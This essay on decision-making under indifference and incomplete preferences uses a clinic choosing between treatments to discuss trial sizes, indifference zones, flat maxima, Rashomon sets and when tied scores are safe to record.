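So far the agent has known the size of each difference she ignored. Often a committee doesn't even know which policy is ahead, and it needs trials to find out. Suppose the results of a single trial have a standard deviation of 1, the true averages of two policies differ by d, and the committee wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference with a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Each policy then needs

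n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / d² ≈ 17.1/d²

trials. The two numbers in brackets are the distances, in standard deviations, that correspond to the 5 percent error and the 90 percent chance. Because d is squared, a difference one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many trials.

Whether this is worth it depends on how often the clinic will use the policy. Picking at random loses d/2 per use on average. After this many trials, the policy with the better average is almost certainly the better one, so testing saves nearly all of that loss. If each trial costs 0.01, the figures are as follows:

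| Difference d | Trials of each policy | Total cost | Uses needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 34 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 171,000 | 3,400 | 690,000 |

The last column grows faster than the number of trials. When d falls to a tenth of its value, testing costs a hundred times as much and saves a tenth as much per use, so the clinic needs a thousand times as many uses to recover the cost.

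The same calculation can help the committee choose its threshold. Suppose quality-adjusted years vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5, and a trial uses resources worth 0.05 quality-adjusted years per patient enrolled. The half-year difference between L and Q is then 0.1 standard deviations, and with ten thousand patients to treat, the clinic should run the trial. With that many patients, a trial of this design breaks even when the difference is about 0.2 years. If the difference is smaller, the committee does better to pick an option without a trial.

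The committee still has no reason to ignore a difference it can detect without effort. It knows without any trial that L⁺ is better than L, because L⁺ is the same treatment with an extra month of life. Choosing L would save no effort, and every patient would lose that month.

#### The indifference zone

*Review on ranking and selection* traces this kind of choice to agricultural and clinical work in the 1950s, and statisticians have studied it since. Robert Bechhofer proposed in 1954 that the experimenter first state the smallest difference that matters to her. Options that differ by less than this are in the indifference zone, where she doesn't mind which one she gets. In the simplest version of his procedure, as Milton and Rizvi describe it, she takes the same number of samples from each option and selects the one with the best result. She takes enough samples to have at least a stated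 probability of selecting the best option whenever it leads the second best by at least the difference she specified.

Choosing an option takes fewer trials than the test above, because the experimenter doesn't have to prove that the option is better. For two policies and a smallest relevant difference of 0.1, about 540 trials of each give a 95 percent chance of choosing correctly, instead of 1,700. At a difference of 0.01, the gains from choosing the better policy make up for running the trials after about 240,000 uses instead of 690,000.

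With more than two policies, Bechhofer's guarantee may not protect against choosing one that is clearly worse than the best. Suppose three policies are worth 14, 13.9 and 13 years, and the committee cares about differences of half a year or more. The guarantee doesn't apply because the best policy leads the second by only 0.1 years, so the committee has no assurance that it will avoid even the policy worth 13. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, argue that it is better to guarantee a *good* selection, meaning a high probability of choosing an option within a stated tolerance of the best. That guarantee covers this case, with either of the top two policies counting as a good selection. It also compares every option with the best one, as the self-torturer needed to do.

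The number of trials needed per policy rises slowly as the number of policies grows. The clinic that could give either treatment to each of ten patient groups had 1,024 possible policies. About 3,000 trials of each policy are enough to choose one within 0.1 of the best with 95 percent probability. That is less than six times as many trials per policy as are needed to choose between two policies, but the total is about three million. If what happens in one group doesn't affect the others, the committee can avoid most of these trials by comparing the two treatments separately in each group.

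### Flat maxima

Many decisions involve choosing a point on a continuous range, such as a dose, a price or a date. In these decisions, a choice far from the best one often does nearly as well. *Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions, 2006) gives the example of nitrogen fertiliser on wheat, where a wide range of rates usually earns almost as much as the most profitable one. Economists and psychologists call this a flat maximum.

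Near a smooth peak, the loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors hardly matter. The self-torturer's total at setting n, for example, is 100 − (n − 200)²/400, so missing the best setting, 200, by 10 loses him 0.25 points, and missing it by 40 loses him 4. A small threshold can therefore cover a wide range of options, as his 4-point threshold does by covering every setting from 160 to 240.

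Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, calculated how much subjects in psychological experiments lose by departing from the best policy. In one example, a subject has to say which of two lights is brighter and earns one cent for each correct answer. Her probability that the first light is brighter varies from trial to trial, with every value from zero to one equally likely. She should choose the first light whenever this probability is above one half, which earns her 0.75 cents per trial on average. If she chooses it only when the probability is above three quarters, she still earns 0.69 cents, a loss of about 8 percent. Even if she draws a new cutoff at random each time, she loses only about 11 percent. If she ignored the lights and tossed a coin, she would lose a third.

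They found the result awkward for experimenters, who rely on payments to make subjects behave optimally, but reassuring about everyone else. They thought the world keeps working despite many bad decisions because most of them lead to only small losses. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) also describes an advantage of flatness. If several prediction methods perform about equally well, people can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

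The best dose on a flat peak is also hard to find by trial. Halving the distance between a dose and the best dose cuts the difference in their results to a quarter, so it takes sixteen times as many trials to tell the two apart by direct comparison. Because those extra trials would gain so little, the committee can usually stop once it has found the flat region, unless results get sharply worse nearby, for example at a dose where the treatment becomes toxic.

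Winterfeldt and Edwards warn that a small percentage of a very large stake is still a large loss. If the better of two doses gives patients 14 years and the other gives 1 percent less, choosing the worse dose loses 0.14 years per patient, or 1,400 years over the clinic's ten thousand patients. But the clinic would need almost 14,000 trial patients to find out which dose is better with 95 percent reliability, which is more patients than it expects to treat.

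## What is lost when unranked policies are declared equal?

The committee could calculate those losses because everyone had accepted the multiplication. If the doubtful member still rejects it, L and Q remain unranked, and nobody can say how much would be lost by choosing the wrong one. The chair may want to give both policies the same score anyway, because the committee has to adopt something and a tie seems like a fair description when no member can say which policy is better.

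### When a month decides everything

The doubtful member can't rank L⁺ against Q either, so by the same reasoning that pair is a tie. But if L⁺ is equal to Q, and Q is equal to L, then by transitivity L⁺ is equal to L, although everyone prefers L⁺. Wentworth and Lorell's post *Why Not Subagents?* has an example with the same problem, in which two friends share a pizza. Giving unranked toppings the same utility would make all three toppings equal, but both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

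The committee can avoid the contradiction by declaring only one of the pairs equal. If it declares L equal to Q, then L⁺ must rank above Q, and a single month decides the choice between five more years of life and much better health. If it declares L⁺ equal to Q, then Q must rank above L. How L compares with Q now depends on which version of L the committee happened to discuss first. A manufacturer who knew the committee had declared L and Q equal could win the contract by adding any small benefit to its treatment.

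The committee can instead keep both ties and stop treating equality as transitive. But then it can't give each policy a single score, which was the point of declaring them equal.

The possible loss depends on how wide the range of unranked options is. The doubtful member could not rank L against any version of Q that offered from 13 to 18 years. Suppose the clinic already uses L, compares every proposal only with L, and marks a proposal "equal" if the member can't rank it. The clinic would mark both the 13-year and 18-year versions of Q "equal". If the 13-year version is cheaper, the clinic may adopt it, and each patient would get five fewer years at 90 percent quality than under the 18-year version. A half-year threshold on an agreed scale would limit the loss to one quality-adjusted year, because every proposal marked "equal" would be within half a year of L.

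The opposite mistake, calling equal options unranked, is harmless. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that it makes an agent no easier to exploit, provided she still prefers either option to the other once it is slightly improved. So a committee that doesn't know whether two policies are equal or unranked does better to record them as unranked.

### Telling them apart by trade

*Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler 2009) uses only an agent's strict preferences to tell indifference from incompleteness. The agent is indifferent between two options if they are equally good in Halldén's positive sense, meaning that the same options are better than each and the same options are worse. We can apply this test to the doubtful member and to the colleague who values L and Q at exactly 13.5.

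| | Better than L | Better than Q |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | L⁺ and Q⁺ | L⁺ and Q⁺ |
| Doubtful member | L⁺ only | Q⁺ only |

*The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler 2025) gives an equivalent test in terms of trades. A series of trades is harmful if it takes the agent from a better option to a worse one. Two options are indifferent if trading one for the other can never turn a harmless series into a harmful one.

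The tests agree for the colleague because everything he ranks above L he also ranks above Q. Suppose he holds Q after a series of trades that has been harmless so far, and he then trades Q for L. This trade could make the series harmful only if he had started with something better than L. But that would also be better than Q, so the series would already have been harmful. The doubtful member ranks L⁺ above L but not above Q, so she can trade L⁺ for Q harmlessly, and then trading Q for L makes the series harmful.

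The test's result depends on which options the agent includes. If L and Q are the only policies that will ever exist, then nothing is better or worse than either of them, and the doubtful member counts as indifferent. That seems right, since nothing she could do would reveal a difference. The committee therefore has to consider what else it might be offered before deciding whether a tie is safe.

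Mandler concludes that once we allow gaps, pairs without a preference are common and true indifference almost disappears. The clinic's numbers fit this. For someone who trusts the multiplication, only one length of life under Q ties exactly with L, while the doubtful member's gap spans five years. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment suggests that ties are less rare in practice, because most people whose choices showed gaps also had ties. But if a committee member says only "I have no preference", and the options differ as much as L and Q do, a gap is a better guess than a tie.

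### Which value did the patients give up?

Suppose the chair wins, and the protocol lists both policies at 13.5. A patient who reads it will learn that the clinic considered the treatments equally good, but not that choosing Q means giving up five years of life, or that choosing L means living at 70 percent quality instead of 90. If the clinic chooses Q and she would have wanted the longer life, the protocol gives her no reason to object.

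Mandler's introduction to *Economics without Preferences* (2025) describes a case where this biases public decisions. People consistently say that a slightly dirtier environment would do far more harm than a slightly cleaner one would do good, so they have a range of values for the environment rather than a single price. Suppose each resident of a town would pay $20 for a slightly cleaner lake but would want $100 to accept a slightly dirtier one. A factory that dirties the lake and brings each resident $50 passes a cost-benefit test at the first price and fails it at the second. Mandler writes that practically minded economists use the smallest valuations people report, which gives them a clear recommendation but biases it against public goods.

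Developers of language models can lose the same information. As Benavoli and colleagues explain, people who help train these models must pick one of two answers and cannot call them incomparable. A second model then learns from their choices to predict which answers people prefer. Someone who finds one answer more accurate and the other kinder may pick differently on different days. A model that turns her choices into scores will tend to score the two answers about equally, so it will predict that a small improvement to either one would make her prefer it.

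### What about a third policy?

A committee that declares L and Q exactly equal still has some reason to keep looking, since a third policy might beat both, but it doesn't know where to look. If the committee records why it can't rank them, it knows that a drug that eased the side effects of L would decide the choice, and so would evidence of better survival under Q.

The clinic might also notice that it doesn't have to give every patient the same treatment. Suppose half the patients would value a year under L at 55 percent of a healthy year, and the other half at 80 percent. L is then worth 11 quality-adjusted years to the first group and 16 to the second, or 13.5 on average, the same as Q. But if the clinic lets patients choose, the first group takes Q and the second takes L, and the average rises to (13.5 + 16)/2 = 14.75. If the clinic instead gave everyone the same treatment because the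 averages are tied, it would lose 1.25 quality-adjusted years per patient, or 12,500 over ten thousand patients.

This works only for patients who can rank the treatments themselves. Those who can't would need another way to choose, but the clinic would still have found out which patients they are.

### Who breaks the tie?

Once two policies have the same score, the choice between them has to depend on something else, which may be the price, the order of the agenda, or a setting in a computer program that nobody on the committee has seen.

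In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 patients and four treatments. For some patients, treatments 1 and 2 were equally good and better than the rest. For the others, treatment 3 was best. They trained eleven standard methods for recommending treatments on the same data, and because each method had to name one treatment, the methods gave conflicting advice. The conflict is harmless if two treatments are equal in every way that matters. But the data covered only one outcome, and real treatments also differ in side effects and cost, so whoever picked the software would also be deciding, without knowing it, which side effects and costs patients face.

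People do seem to care how such choices are settled. Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, studied 100 people playing a game in which one player proposes how to split €20 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing, so rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money for fairness. Players first chose whether to accept or reject, and could then set their own odds instead, such as a 40 percent chance of accepting. More than 90 percent used intermediate odds at least once, and those who did used them for about half of the possible splits. They were also willing to pay to have their odds carried out, and paid more when the odds were close to even. Someone indifferent between accepting and rejecting should pay nothing. Qiu and Ong infer that forcing undecided people into all-or-nothing choices may make them considerably worse off. However,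 a player with a complete ranking might also pay if she thinks a greedy offer deserves some risk of rejection.

### Policies that score alike and act differently

The committee at least knows how L and Q differ. Policies can also get the same score because the measure leaves out what distinguishes them.

Statisticians have a name for a collection of models that perform almost equally well. If f₀ is the best model found and ε is a small margin, the **Rashomon set** contains every model f for which

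loss(f) ≤ loss(f₀) + ε,

where the loss measures how badly a model's predictions fit the data. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, trace the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of a murder never converge on one truth. The definition is the committee's threshold rule again, with errors in place of quality-adjusted years. It ensures that the members are nearly equal on one measure. If other measures matter too, and each member does better on some of them, the members may be unranked overall.

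Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital with too few places in a care programme. A patient qualified if she would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the coming year, and the hospital admitted the patients ranked highest by a model's predictions. In the original data, the Black patients selected were considerably sicker than the White patients selected, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. Among models whose loss was within 0.01 of the best, even the fairest selection had Black patients with about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as White patients. Other possible selections had just as many qualified patients and a ratio of about 0.9.

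Nobody could have chosen that fairer selection at the time, because Jain and colleagues constructed it using illnesses the hospital could not yet have known about. They argue that knowing such selections exist should prompt decision-makers to gather the information needed to find more of them. A hospital that declared its best models equal and picked one would have no reason to gather that information.

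#### Eighty-two identical taxis

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) studies policies that make a series of choices. In its simulation, a taxi must collect and deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. Gross, Betten and Spieker computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random starting point of the training.

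Gross and colleagues compared the networks by mapping every situation each one could reach, with its probability, instead of watching a sample of trips. Eighty-two of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs, but they differed internally in how much weight they gave to information such as fuel and location. The definition of a Rashomon set used here is stricter than usual because it requires members to behave identically on the original task and differ internally.

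They then took five such networks and gave them more jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all of them.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Third | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
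| One of the five at random | 100% | 88% | 42% | 5% | 0% |
| Majority vote at each step | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best use of any member's action | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the original task, an operator would have had every reason to call the five policies equal and delete four of them. With seven jobs, the remaining policy could have been anywhere from certain to fail to certain to succeed, depending on which one she had kept.

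The last row comes from a policy that allows any action that at least one of the five networks would take. Gross and colleagues showed that some way of choosing among those actions always succeeds, even with ten jobs. Someone still has to find it, and an operator who chose freely among the permitted actions might run out of fuel. But the search covers only 6,209 situations instead of 72,064. The percentages come from one small simulated world, so they are weak evidence about other tasks. The clinic faces a similar risk if L and Q do equally well in a trial that enrolled nobody over 70 and the clinic then treats many older patients.

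### Using a second criterion inside the set

If near-equal policies may differ in other ways, the committee can keep them all and use those differences to choose among them. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, designed a learning method that gives a doctor several treatments with similar expected results. The doctor can then consider side effects and the patient's wishes.

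Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues offer two ways to build such a set. In the simpler one, the analyst estimates a range for the average result of each treatment and keeps every treatment whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end. In their simulation, one version of this method returned exactly treatments 1 and 2 for 81 percent of the patients for whom those two were best. It returned treatment 3 alone for all the others.

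The second method was applied to 18,538 cycles of hormone treatment for in-vitro fertilisation, with six dose levels. The aim was to produce as many egg-containing follicles as possible. As the method was made more selective, it tended to remove the high doses and keep the middle ones. Most patients still had several doses in their set, so a doctor could pick the lowest and reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries, a dangerous side effect.

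The second criterion can still do harm, because both methods are designed only to include at least one of the best treatments, and the set may also contain worse ones. The simpler method is also a form of interval dominance, so it would keep L even when L⁺ is available. The committee should therefore remove L before it applies a second criterion such as the number of forms.

The committee can also reverse the order of the criteria. *SafeAdapt* (2026) uses the term "Rashomon set" for a range of settings within which every policy is safe on a given task. A designer who starts with such a set can search it for the best-performing policy without giving up safety on that task.

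### The case for calling it a tie

All this takes work, and the chair can reasonably say that patients are waiting. A tie ends the meeting, staff understand it, and a computer can store it as a number. By contrast, Mandler grants that when people have ranges of values instead of exact ones, many policies will pass any test of efficiency, and sometimes all of them will. A government that asks for advice learns very little if no policy is ruled out.

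The chair also has a good theoretical point, because Mandler holds that no behaviour can distinguish indifference from a missing preference when an agent chooses only once. Suppose the committee must choose between L and Q today, with no other policy available and no way to change the decision later. Members may toss a coin whether they call the policies equal or unranked, and patients fare just as well either way.

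That is a strong reason to declare a tie to finish one meeting, but a weaker reason to keep the tied score in the clinic's files, because others may later use it for comparisons the committee never considered. Recording that policies are unranked need not prevent decisions either. When Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested their approach on records of accident victims who might need a massive blood transfusion, their preferred method left the decision to doctors for only 15 percent of new patients and recommended a single course of action for the rest. The estimated results were similar to those the doctors had achieved.

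An agent can safely treat two unranked policies as equal if the following conditions hold:

- She has compared all the available policies with one another, and has removed every policy that is worse than another.
- She chooses once, or one selection settles all her later choices, so that no series of trades can take her to something worse than she gave up.
- She uses the tie only for this choice, and doesn't derive a score from it for an improved version or for any other policy.
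- She has no affordable way to learn more, and no third policy within reach that would avoid the conflict.
- She knows what will break the tie, and would accept the result whichever way it went.

A doctor with one patient, two treatments and no chance to switch later may well meet all five conditions, if the patient has no preference either. The clinic revises its protocol every year and could let its patients choose, so it fails at least two of the conditions.
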